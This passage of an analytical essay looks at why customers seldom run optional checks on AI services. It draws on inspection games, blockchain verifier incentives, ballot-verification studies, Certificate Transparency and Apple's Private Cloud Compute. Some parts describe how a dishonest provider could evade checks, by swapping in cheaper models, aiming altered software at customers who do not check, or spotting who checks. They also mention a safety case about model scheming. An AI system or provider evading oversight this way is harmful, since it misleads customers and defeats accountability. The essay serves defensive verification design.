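Parts of Herley's argument are open to challenge. He knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm, but Felt and colleagues later mentioned warnings that alerted people in Syria and China to real attacks. Average figures are also a poor guide to the risks for a dissident or a hospital, who may have far more to lose than the typical user. The calculations show that ignoring the advice was sensible on average, but they don't show that users had worked this out.

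A more serious problem is that attacks may be rare partly because browsers and some users already check. Herley observes that phishing sites almost never used certificates, because attackers preferred having none to risking a warning. Checking could therefore be worth more than the harm people suffer under current habits.

The method still works well for comparing ways to run the same check. Suppose an engineer paid $50 an hour spends 10 minutes on each of the 24 checks a day that Phala's hourly hardware reports require. That costs $73,000 a year. If a breach would cost the customer $500,000 and has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, a perfect check would save $25,000 a year on average, so checking by hand would cost more than it saves. But if the engineer could write a program in two weeks to run the check automatically, it would cost about $4,000 plus some upkeep and easily be worth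 it.

### The inspection game

Herley's formula assumes a fixed rate of attacks, but a provider tempted to cheat will consider how often customers check. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose a provider could secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sells. The provider gains G if the customer doesn't notice and loses P if the customer does. A check costs the customer c and prevents a loss of L.

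| | Provider cheats | Provider is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Customer −c, provider −P | Customer −c, provider 0 |
| Customer doesn't check | Customer −L, provider G | Customer 0, provider 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable if c is less than L. If the customer always checks, the provider stays honest. The customer is then wasting money on checks, so they stop. The provider then starts cheating, which gives the customer a reason to check again.

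The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Let q be the check rate and r the rate of cheating. The provider does equally well by cheating or being honest when:

(1 − q) × G − q × P = 0, so q = G ÷ (G + P)

The customer does equally well by checking or not when the cost of a check equals the expected loss without one:

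c = r × L, so r = c ÷ L

For example, suppose G is $1,000, P is $19,000, c is $50 and L is $10,000. The customer checks 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5% of the time, and the provider cheats 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5% of the time. The provider therefore cheats without being caught 0.5% × 95% of the time, or about one time in 210.

In the formula, the check rate doesn't depend on the cost of a check. If a better tool reduces the cost from $50 to $10, customers still check 5% of the time, but cheating falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. At the old rate of cheating, customers with the cheaper tool would check every time, so the provider has to cheat less. By the same logic, a larger penalty reduces checking but doesn't change how often the provider cheats. If the penalty P rises from 19 to 99, the check rate falls to 1% and the cheating rate stays at 0.5%.

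If a company releases an easier verification tool and sees no increase in use, the tool may still have deterred cheating, but only if potential cheats knew about it.

People in experiments follow some of these predictions. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) found support for the prediction that harsher punishment leads to less inspection. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) assigned 200 people to be "citizens", who could steal from each other, or "inspectors", who could pay to detect theft. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspection, which the theory doesn't predict. A cheaper check would therefore probably have both effects.

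The prediction about penalties depends on how the game is set up. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied a version in which theory predicted that fines would deter people from breaking the rules, and in the experiment they did.

The formulas assume that a check always detects cheating, that both sides are rational and know the payoffs, and that there is only one customer. If a check caught only half of cases, both rates would double. The formulas also cover only deliberate cheating. Most of the faults Moonshot found in other companies' versions of its models seem to have been mistakes, and fear of getting caught won't deter a provider that doesn't know its service is faulty.

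The formula fits real check rates in some cases but not in others. Docker's 0.05% fits if a dishonest publisher stands to lose about 2,000 times what it could gain, which may be true of a well-known company. But a thief who has stolen a publisher's account loses very little if caught. If the thief's gain (G) is 19 and loss (P) is 1, customers should check 95% of the time, and they plainly don't.

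One likely reason is that few people are able and willing to carry out such attacks. If attacks on a package are rarer than c ÷ L whatever customers do, each customer saves money by never checking. Another is that many customers use the same package, so each can hope somebody else will check it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) described a game in which everybody in a group benefits if at least one member does something costly. Suppose n customers use the same AI service, and each gains b if anyone checks it and raises the alarm. A check still costs $50. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that would cost each customer $10,000, b is $100.

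A customer who checks ends up with b − c. One who doesn't gets b, but only if one of the others checks. If every customer checks with probability p, the two choices are equally good when:

b − c = b × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹), so (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c ÷ b

The chance that nobody checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which works out as:

P(nobody checks) = (c ÷ b)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

| Number of customers | Each customer checks | Nobody checks |
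|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46.3% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% |

The table shows that each customer checks less often in a larger group, as expected, but also that larger groups are less likely to contain anyone who checks. As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches c ÷ b, which is 50% here. If the chance of a fault were below 0.5%, b would be less than $50 and no customer would check.

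Experiments contradict the prediction about large groups. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% of people in groups of three volunteered, almost exactly as predicted. In the group of 103, 21% volunteered, about 30 times the predicted rate. All 16 of the larger groups had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of the groups of three at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost.

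*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, although each person volunteered less often. The paper explains this by assuming that people's choices vary somewhat at random. In a crowd of 100, a few people will probably act even if the theory predicts that they won't.

This is encouraging for checks that protect everyone once a single customer reports a problem. However, the participants all knew they were playing and could volunteer with one choice on a screen. An AI customer has to find out that the check exists, and may need an engineer to run it. People may also be more willing to give up €5 once than to keep paying for checks that almost always pass.

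### The verifier's dilemma

The most thorough research on the incentive to check concerns blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep without a central owner. On Ethereum, one of the largest, computers called miners used to compete to add the next block of entries and earn a reward. They were also supposed to verify each other's blocks without pay, but a miner who spent time on this could fall behind in the race. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma and argued that rational miners had good reason to accept blocks without verifying them.

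The term now also covers a more general problem. When cheating is rare, checking isn't worth the cost, but if everybody stops checking, cheating becomes profitable. *opML* (2024), which describes a way to run AI models and post the results to a blockchain, includes a version of this inspection game. In it, a check costs c, catching a cheat earns a reward R, and missing one causes a loss L. If a provider cheats at random on a share of tasks below c ÷ (R + L), nobody checks, because checking would cost more than it earned. With a $50 check, a $10,000 reward and a $10,000 loss, that threshold is 0.25% of tasks.

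Rewarding people who find cheating can fail to keep them checking, because if the rewards stop the cheating, there are no more rewards to earn. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed a scheme of this kind, in which anyone could challenge a result and the blockchain would enforce rewards and penalties once it was clear who was right. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that when checkers report only pass or fail, no system of payments has an equilibrium in which the provider is always honest and the checkers always check. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) applies the same reasoning to checks on how an AI model was trained. However large the fixed reward, cheating can become so rare that the reward doesn't cover the cost of looking for it.

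*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) calculates how often checks would happen in a rollup, a system that computes away from the main blockchain and posts only claims about the results. Anyone who posts a false claim could in principle steal everything in the system, but a single honest checker can stop the theft. In the paper's example, a thief gains $1 billion if the false claim goes unchecked and loses a $1 million deposit if caught, so by the inspection-game formula the lone checker checks 99.9% of the time.

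Adding more checkers makes this system slightly less safe. The checkers share the reward, so cheating must be more common before checking is worthwhile. With 12 checkers, each checks only 44% of the time. The chance that at least one checks is still 99.9%, but false claims become almost four times as common, rising from about 0.9 to 3.4 per million. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than this, because some people check for altruistic reasons or to protect their reputation.

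Rewards can also attract fraud. If the checker receives the cheat's whole deposit, someone who secretly plays both roles can delay the system with false claims and lose nothing. In practice, rollups pay the checker only part of the deposit and destroy the rest.

### Planted errors and attention tests

If honest providers leave checkers with no errors to find, the system's designer can plant some. Teutsch later co-designed TrueBit, a system for checking computations. It was designed to plant a wrong answer in about one in every 1,000 tasks and pay a jackpot to whoever reported it. If a check costs $50, the jackpot would have to be at least $50,000 for checkers to break even, because they would find only about one planted error in 1,000 checks. The system must also hide which tasks contain planted errors, or people will claim the jackpot without checking anything else.

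A planted error does no real harm, so a checker who misses one loses nothing unless the designer adds a reward or a penalty. Mamageishvili and Felten calculate that checkers will check every claim if the share of false ones is above c ÷ (R + L), where c is the cost of a check, R is the reward for catching a false claim, and L is the loss from missing one. A provider would never keep making enough false claims, since it would lose its deposit each time, but the designer could plant them instead.

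A scheme can test whether checkers are paying attention by sometimes requiring them to post a response, when only someone who has done the full computation can tell that one is due. Suppose a response is due for one claim in 100, at random, and a checker who fails to post it loses $6,000. Skipping a check then saves $50 but loses $60 on average, so checkers do better to run every check even if nobody ever cheats. *Looking for Attention* (2025) develops a randomized test of this kind.

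Theory and simulations support these remedies. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) reports that the problem got worse in simulations when fewer transactions were invalid, and suggests that designers might ensure that some are invalid. Small miners were the most tempted to skip verification. In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki analyze a mix of malicious, altruistic and self-interested participants and find that fines combined with planted errors can restore honest checking.

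Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether planted errors or attention tests made people check more often on a working blockchain. The penalties would also be harder to copy in AI services. A rollup can take a careless checker's deposit automatically, but an AI service's customers don't normally pay a deposit, and few would accept a fine for failing to check their own supplier. A provider could offer a refund to customers who spot a planted bad report, which would at least pay for some of their effort.

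### Who bears the loss

The L in these formulas is only the part of the loss that the customer bears, which depends on contracts and the law. By 2009, US banks covered most of their customers' losses from online fraud. Under Regulation E, a customer who reported an unauthorized transfer within two days of discovering it was liable for at most $50, even after a mistake as careless as writing the PIN on the card. Herley concluded that customers had little reason to try to prevent losses that their bank would repay. The banks had a much stronger reason, and they could build automatic checks for all customers at once.

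Customers of AI services often handle other people's data. Suppose a clinic uses an AI service that promises to keep prompts private, and a leak would cost the clinic $10,000 and its patients $90,000. If the clinic bears only its own loss, the inspection game gives the same 0.5% rate of cheating as before. If the law makes the clinic compensate its patients, its loss L rises to $100,000 and the rate falls to 0.05%. In theory the clinic still checks 5% of the time, though Rauhut's second experiment suggests it would check more.

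The law or the contract could put the loss on the provider instead. Leaving out the patients' losses, suppose the provider must repay the clinic's $10,000 whenever a fault comes to light later, even if the clinic skipped the check. If 5% of unchecked faults come to light, the provider's expected gain from cheating a clinic that doesn't check falls from $1,000 to $500. The equilibrium check rate falls from 5% to 2.6%, and the cheating rate rises slightly, to 0.53%, because the clinic has a little less to lose. If 10% come to light, the provider's expected gain from cheating is zero, even if no clinic ever checks.

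Logs and outside investigations are valuable even to customers who never look at them, because they increase the chance that a fault comes to light. They are less of a deterrent to a small provider that could go bankrupt before paying compensation.

A provider might try to avoid this liability with a contract that excludes claims from customers who didn't run the published check. Whether a court would enforce that clause depends on the contract and the country. If the clause were enforced, the provider would rarely have to pay anyone. Customers who ran the check and saw it fail would have stopped before they lost anything, and customers who skipped it would have no claim. Only customers whose check had wrongly passed could recover their losses.

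## When a few checkers can protect everyone else

Low check rates matter less if one customer's check can protect the others. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, looked into why remote logins to a Linux machine had become about half a second slower. The cause was a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Freund warned people before the backdoor had reached most of the stable Linux versions in use, which protected millions of people who had not checked xz themselves.

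### The detection formula

Suppose a fault reaches k customers, and each of them independently completes a check and reports the failure with probability r. The chance that one customer doesn't expose the fault is 1 − r, so the chance that none of the k customers does is (1 − r)ᵏ. Therefore:

P(fault exposed) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If only one customer in 1,000 checks and reports (r = 0.1%), the results are:

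| Customers who receive the fault | Chance that somebody exposes it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

As a rule of thumb, if a share r of customers run the check, a fault has a 95% chance of exposure once it reaches about 3 ÷ r customers. Even at Docker's 0.05%, that is only 6,000 customers, provided everyone who finds a failure reports it. This is the best reply to the low figures for optional checks, and it is a strong one for a popular service.

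But the formula makes generous assumptions. It holds r fixed as the group grows, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma people check less often in larger groups. It also assumes that customers check independently, that one report is enough, and that the provider can't choose who receives the fault.

### Shared tools and late alarms

Customers often use the same verification tool, so they miss the same faults. If there is a chance b that the tool can't detect a particular fault, the formula becomes:

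P(fault exposed) = (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − r)ᵏ)

If b is 20%, the chance of exposure never exceeds 80%, however many customers run the tool. Phala's verification tool had signature checking turned off, and the public registry that re-tests hardware reports inherited the flaw. A customer who consulted both would have learned little more from two passes than from one.

The number of customers can also be misleading. If 10,000 people use a service through 50 employers, and each employer's IT department decides whether to check, k is 50. At r = 0.1%, the chance of exposure is then about 5%, rather than the 99.995% it would be if k were 10,000.

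Relying on a few checkers works much better for faults that do their damage slowly, because even a reliable alarm may come too late. If a fault reaches customers one after another, the average number who receive it before the first alarm is (1 − r) ÷ r, which is 999 at r = 0.1%. Customers who were given a cheaper model than the one advertised have had some worse answers and might get a refund, but nobody can undo the leak if the fault is software that copies their prompts.

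### How many reports it takes

Researchers have studied the reporting problem most closely in elections. Many US polling places use ballot-marking devices, computers that let voters choose candidates on a screen and then print a paper ballot. Voters are supposed to read the printout before feeding it into a scanner. If malware has changed the printout, a recount of the paper will confirm the wrong result, so the defense depends on voters noticing the change.

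For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified real voting machines so that every printed ballot had one race wrong, and invited 241 people to vote without telling them the study was about security. Of the 91 who got no extra help, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error.

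The researchers tried several ways to improve this:

| What they added | Participants | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 6.7% |
| A question after printing: had they reviewed each selection? | 31 | 12.9% |
| A statement after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 16.0% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the statement | 13 | 38.5% |
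| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 85.7% |

The groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Eleven of the 30 people in the sign group didn't notice the sign. The list worked best, probably because voters could hold it next to the printout and compare the two. But the researchers had picked the candidates on it at random, so they were unfamiliar to the voters, and people might compare less carefully with a list of their own favorites.

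Most voters seem able to check their printed ballots. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum and colleagues, 2022), participants who were required to examine their ballots for changes made four errors in 1,440 contests. In an earlier experiment with 108 people, *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020), most voters could verify their printed ballots, but most didn't. *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* (Appel) describes observations at a real polling place, where half the voters didn't inspect their printed ballots and the other half spent an average of 3.9 seconds on a ballot with 18 contests.

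By the detection formula, 6.6% should be plenty. Suppose 100,000 people vote and the winner's margin is 0.5%, or 500 votes. Switching 250 votes closes the gap. Because some voters will catch and correct the error, the attacker has to misprint a few more:

misprinted ballots = votes to switch ÷ (1 − d)

where d is the share of misprints that voters catch. At d = 6.6%, the attacker misprints 268 ballots and about 18 voters complain. The chance that at least one complains is practically 100%.

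But 18 complaints among 100,000 voters wouldn't prove much. Some people complain at every election because they pressed the wrong button, and voters can't prove what they chose on the screen. Officials need a threshold for how many complaints justify rerunning an election, because if a handful were enough, an attacker could disrupt one by recruiting people to complain.

Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many misprints voters would have to catch for complaints to reach various thresholds. The results for a 0.5% margin are below:

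| Election design | Officials act when complaints come from | Voters must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses a ballot-marking device | 1% of voters | Over 80% of misprints |
| Everyone uses a ballot-marking device | 0.1% of voters | Over 29% |
| 5% of voters use one | 1% of those voters | Over 17% |
| 1.8% use one, as in Maryland | 1% of those voters | Over 6.7% |

Checking works better when few voters use the devices, because an attacker must then misprint a large share of those voters' ballots to change the result. If everyone marks a paper ballot by hand, no machine can misprint it, although officials still have to audit the count. Bernhard and colleagues consider hand marking the safest option for now.

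They also think their model is optimistic, since it assumes the attacker picks ballots at random. Malware could instead target people who use large text or an audio ballot, because they would find it harder to read the printout.

Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, describes election officials auditing the machines instead of leaving the whole job to voters. Officials can run this delegated check as often as they choose. But Bernhard and colleagues cite earlier work concluding that testing machines before or during an election can't reliably rule out misprinting.

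### Estonia's internet voters

Estonians can vote online and then use a phone app to verify that their vote arrived. An attacker who controls a voter's computer would also have to defeat the phone check. *I-voting*, a page by RIA, the state authority that operates the collection server, reports that nearly 10% of internet voters ran this check in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest share to date. There seems to be no published rate for the October 2025 local elections. Valimised.ee, the official election site, reports that people cast 270,818 of the 594,117 votes in those elections online.

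Treating those local elections as a single national contest with a 0.5% margin gives a rough idea of whether 10% is enough. An attacker would need to switch about 1,485 votes to change the outcome. If 10% of victims verified their votes and corrected them, the attacker would have to alter about 1,650, and about 165 people would see the wrong vote on their phones. A verification rate of a little over 3% would be enough if officials investigated after 50 such complaints, but it would have to be about 25% if they waited for 500.

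These figures assume that everyone who sees a wrong result reports it and that malware can't predict who will verify. Nearly 10% is a high rate for an optional check. Under these assumptions, it would make a large attack hard to hide, but it would offer little protection in a village council race decided by five votes.

An AI customer can be in a better position than a voter. If a hardware report fails because the software hash is wrong, the customer can forward the signed report and anyone can repeat the comparison, so one complaint may be enough. A customer who says that a model's answers have got worse is much more like the voter. Statistical tests of model identity are in between, because they flag some honest providers.

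### Faults aimed at a few customers

Having many customers doesn't help if the attacker targets only a few of them. Suppose a hacked or dishonest provider sends altered software to ten customers, perhaps the law firms on one side of a lawsuit, and the correct software to everybody else. If 0.1% of customers check and report (r = 0.1%), the chance of exposure is 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 26% of customers to check and report, or 95% of them if the attacker had only one target.

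A provider may also be able to tell which customers check. If a service offers its hardware report at a separate address and requires an API key, the provider knows who requested it. If the provider kept the altered software away from nine out of ten checkers, r would fall from 0.1% to 0.01% among the remaining customers, and a fault that reached 10,000 of them would have a 63% chance of exposure.

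One defense is to keep the provider from knowing whose request it is handling. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) sends requests through an outside company's relay, which hides the user's network address, and selects servers at random. It also uses tokens meant to show that a device is allowed to use the service without identifying its owner.

Dittmar and colleagues found a weakness in this part of the design. An extra value stored with the tokens can be used to work out which requests came from the same device. Apple limits the risk by giving all the pieces needed to do this only to the server that processes the request. Linking requests doesn't reveal the user's name, but it is a step toward singling somebody out.

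### Certificate Transparency

Another defense is to make targeted faults public. A transparency log is a public record that people can add to but can't change or delete from without detection. If customers' software refuses anything that isn't in the log, an attacker who wants to fool ten people has to publish the evidence there. The chance of exposure then depends on how many people watch the log, and the ten victims don't have to notice anything.

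The largest system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. It was a response to a 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in which hackers used the company's keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Browsers accepted these certificates because they trusted DigiNotar.

The system now works like this:

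1. Before issuing a certificate for, say, bank.example, the authority sends a draft to several public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set time.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The visitor's browser rejects the certificate unless it has valid timestamps, usually from at least two logs.
5. Auditors check that the operators kept their promises and haven't removed anything.
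6. Monitors read the logs and look for certificates that the bank didn't ask for.

Step 4 is enforced, which gives authorities a strong reason to log every certificate, because visitors can't easily use a site whose certificate isn't in the logs. But the browser checks only that the certificate was logged, so it will accept a fraudulent one that is in the logs. The protection therefore depends on someone doing step 6 and then acting on what they find.

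A bank could in principle read the logs itself. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, found this impractical for ordinary site owners. In 2018 the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. By 2022 monitors had to handle about 15 million new records a day. Most site owners therefore delegate this check as well, by using a monitoring service.

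These services have missed many certificates. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments on 6,000 websites in which monitors missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates, depending on the monitor. Li and colleagues found that even the combined results of five monitors were probably incomplete for some sites. If five monitors each missed 20% of certificates independently, together they would miss only 0.03%, so the monitors probably miss some of the same certificates.

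Sun and colleagues ran their own trial for 52 days in early 2020 and found 14 potential faults in six monitors. One monitor's search was case-sensitive, so an attacker who obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have hidden it from anyone who searched for the address in lowercase, although browsers treat the two as the same. Today's monitors may well be better, since the data are old and the researchers reported the faults to the companies.

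Researchers have proposed ways to check the monitors too. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) describes an extension that would let a site owner verify a monitor's notifications without reading the logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyzes a version with receipts, which a site owner could use after an attack to establish whether the monitor had failed. Several monitors could use the same tests to check one another.

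### The certificates that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, operates public certificate logs and sells a monitoring service. It also runs 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up the network addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice any of them.

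Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why the company's monitoring missed the certificates. The monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses. Its filters weren't good enough to pick out suspicious certificates from the huge number issued for Cloudflare's own sites. And because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare hadn't turned them on for all of its domains.

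On 1 September 2025, somebody outside the company posted about the certificates on Hacker News, a discussion site. Two people then reported them through Cloudflare's official channel for security problems, and staff misjudged both reports. On 3 September a report reached a public mailing list about Certificate Transparency, and Cloudflare replied 34 minutes later. Fina had already revoked most of the certificates, some within minutes of issuing them, and it revoked the rest by the next morning.

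The few alert outsiders did protect everyone, but only more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. An attacker could have done a lot of harm in that time, at least against software that trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted it by default, while Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices did not.

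Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most of the programs that contact services like 1.1.1.1 don't. If Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, those programs could still have accepted them, and the outsiders would have had no log entries to find. Similarly, a log of an AI service's server software gives customers much less protection if their client accepts unlogged software.

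### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator could present a split view, showing the victim a version of the log with the fraudulent entry and everyone else a version without it. Both versions would look complete and correctly signed.

Logs use a structure called a Merkle tree to make such tricks detectable. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes together:

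root = hash(hash(A, B), hash(C, D))

Changing any entry changes the root, which the operator signs. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker can then recalculate the root without seeing the other entries. In a log with a billion entries, such a proof needs only about 30 hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

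In a split view, though, every proof is valid within its own version of the log. The victim and the monitor can discover the fraud only by comparing roots.

They can do this in two ways. The first is gossip, in which browsers, websites and monitors pass on the signed roots they have seen. Two inconsistent roots from the same log prove that its operator cheated. Gossip works only if the victim's root reaches somebody with the other version, and an attacker who controls the victim's connection may be able to prevent that.

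With witnesses, the comparison happens before the victim relies on the log. A witness is an independent organization that remembers the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after verifying that the log has grown without losing anything. Client software then accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are n witnesses and clients require t signatures, the number of witnesses that must sign both versions is at least:

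2t − n

If seven of ten witnesses are required, at least four would have to cheat or suffer a break-in for the operator to get two different versions accepted. If only five are required, the operator could show one version to five honest witnesses and a different one to the rest, and none of them would notice. The requirement therefore has to be more than half of the witnesses.

Certificate Transparency relies mainly on having several logs. Because browsers require timestamps from more than one log, an attacker would need help from a certificate authority and at least two log operators. Some browser makers also run an auditor for all their users, as Google does for Chrome.

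An AI company that logs its own server software often relies on a single log that it runs itself. Witnesses matter more in that case, and customers should ask who the witnesses are and how many signatures the client requires.

### Rebuilding software from source

A log can show that everyone receives the same program, but somebody still has to find out what the program does. Reading the source code helps only if the program was compiled from that code. To check this, an outsider can compile the source code and compare the result with the published program.

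The two files usually differ even if nobody has cheated, because a compiler's output often depends on the time, the folder name or the order in which it reads the source files. Developers have to remove these differences first. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file.

Fairly few people do this work. Several contributors to Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin program, separately build each release and publish signed hashes of the results. The Tor Project makes its privacy browser reproducible. Volunteers for Debian and Arch Linux, two versions of Linux, run servers that automatically rebuild packages and publish which ones match. Google has also rebuilt popular packages from PyPI, npm and the registry for the Rust language since 2025.

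One honest rebuilder can be enough to expose a tampered file, because others can reproduce the mismatch. The detection formula works best in this situation. However, pip, npm and the usual Linux installers don't check the rebuilders' results by default, so a warning protects customers only after someone reads it and withdraws the package. There seems to be no public count of customers who rebuild packages themselves.

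Rebuilding wouldn't have caught the xz backdoor. The attacker had put the malicious code in the source archive that Linux distributors compile, so a rebuild from that archive would have matched the distributed binary. Comparing the archive with the project's public code repository could have raised suspicion, because the two differed.

### Outside inspection of Apple's server software

Apple relies on outside researchers to inspect the PCC server software that it records in a log. In October 2024 Apple released tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac do this. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) lists what researchers can do with these tools, including examining each release, running it on their own computer, modifying it and checking that the log is consistent. Apple also offered rewards for finding flaws.

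At least one outsider has found a serious flaw in PCC's server software. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the flaw, which a researcher at the security company discovered using Apple's tools and which could have undermined PCC's privacy guarantees. Apple awarded the researcher $150,000. Because the flaw was in genuine Apple software, a device could not have detected it by comparing hashes. This is good evidence that the arrangement can work, although the finding came out 21 months after Apple released the tools.

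Academic researchers have paid PCC less attention. Dittmar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they believed they were the first to reverse-engineer its software on users' devices, and that they knew of no deep research on the system other than Apple's own. They found that PCC's answers didn't depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if the servers delete users' data. This test can't confirm the deletion, because a server could keep a copy of the data without using it to answer later requests.

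Apple also makes outside inspection harder than it needs to be. The finished programs can't be rebuilt from source, and they lack the internal names that would make them easier to read. The live service is also hard to test because Apple's servers stop accepting a device's credentials after about 1,000 requests in a day. Dittmar and colleagues sometimes lost theirs for a month or two after only 400 consecutive requests. Apple has good reasons to limit use of a free service, but it could give approved researchers a higher limit.

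The new PCC servers in Google's data centers give inspectors more to cover. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple planned to publish an updated security guide and more documentation for researchers later in the year.

There is no public figure for how many people examine each PCC release. If five skilled researchers each had an independent 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, compared with 20% for a single researcher. The number of devices that check every server's hash doesn't affect these chances.

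## How a safety case should count a check left to customers

A safety case that relies on customers to run a check needs evidence about whether they run it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition in which a safety case applies to "a given operating environment", and customers' habits are part of that environment.

### The premise about customers

A safety case usually consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough. Suppose outside evaluators have tested a model for dangerous abilities, and an invented provider with 500 business customers wants to claim that its service runs only that model. Its case might look like this:

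| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The service runs only the evaluated model | The four claims below |
| Model | The evaluators tested the file with a particular hash | Their signed record |
| Software | The published server program refuses to load any other file | A review of the source code, and trials with altered files |
| Machines | The provider's servers run the published program | Signed hardware reports |
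| **Customers (premise)** | If a server ran anything else, customers would notice | None so far |

The argument links the tested file to the program that loads it, and the program to the machines that run it. But a hardware report covers only the machine that produced it. A dishonest employee could send some customers' traffic to another server that has no valid report, and those customers might be the only outsiders who could find out. So the word "only" in the top claim depends on the premise about customers.

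*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to get strong evidence for the other claims. A TEE runs the evaluation and signs a statement that ties the model's hash to its score. Later, the TEE that serves customers downloads this statement from a public log, hashes the model it has loaded, and aborts if the hashes differ. In a related design, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the model server starts only after a program inside the service has verified the GPU, so customers don't have to examine the GPU's evidence. Both designs reduce the customer's work, but a customer who never verifies the service's own report can't distinguish the service from an ordinary server that skipped these steps.

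Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. An obvious one here is the possibility that most customers never fetch the report. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a similar claim, that monitoring will detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day. A developer facing a defeater has to show that it is wrong, reduce the problem, or record it as a remaining risk that somebody must accept before deployment. The invented provider could measure how often the check is run, build it into customers' software, or make a narrower claim.

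### What published guidance asks for

There seems to be no AI guidance that tells providers to measure how often customers check, although some of it comes close.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite problem, in which a customer relies on the provider's safety case. Its example is a hypothetical robotics company that wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a case that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, but the case depended on Google's internal oversight. A customer gets the model without that oversight, so the argument no longer holds.

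Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply "safety application conditions" with their models, stating how customers must use the model for the safety claim to hold and what customers have to do themselves. One condition could be "The customer's software must verify the hardware report before sending data." Suppliers of components for railways, cars and industrial equipment already provide something similar. The recommendation doesn't include data on how many customers meet the conditions, and without that data a reviewer would know only what customers are supposed to do.

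*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' safety policies, partly on whether they state the assumptions behind them. One policy scored 50% here because it acknowledged that safety cases rest on many assumptions but didn't spell them out. The paper also calls for evidence that the assumptions are justified. A check rate would be this kind of evidence, though the paper's examples concern the model and its testers, such as whether the model's written reasoning is faithful.

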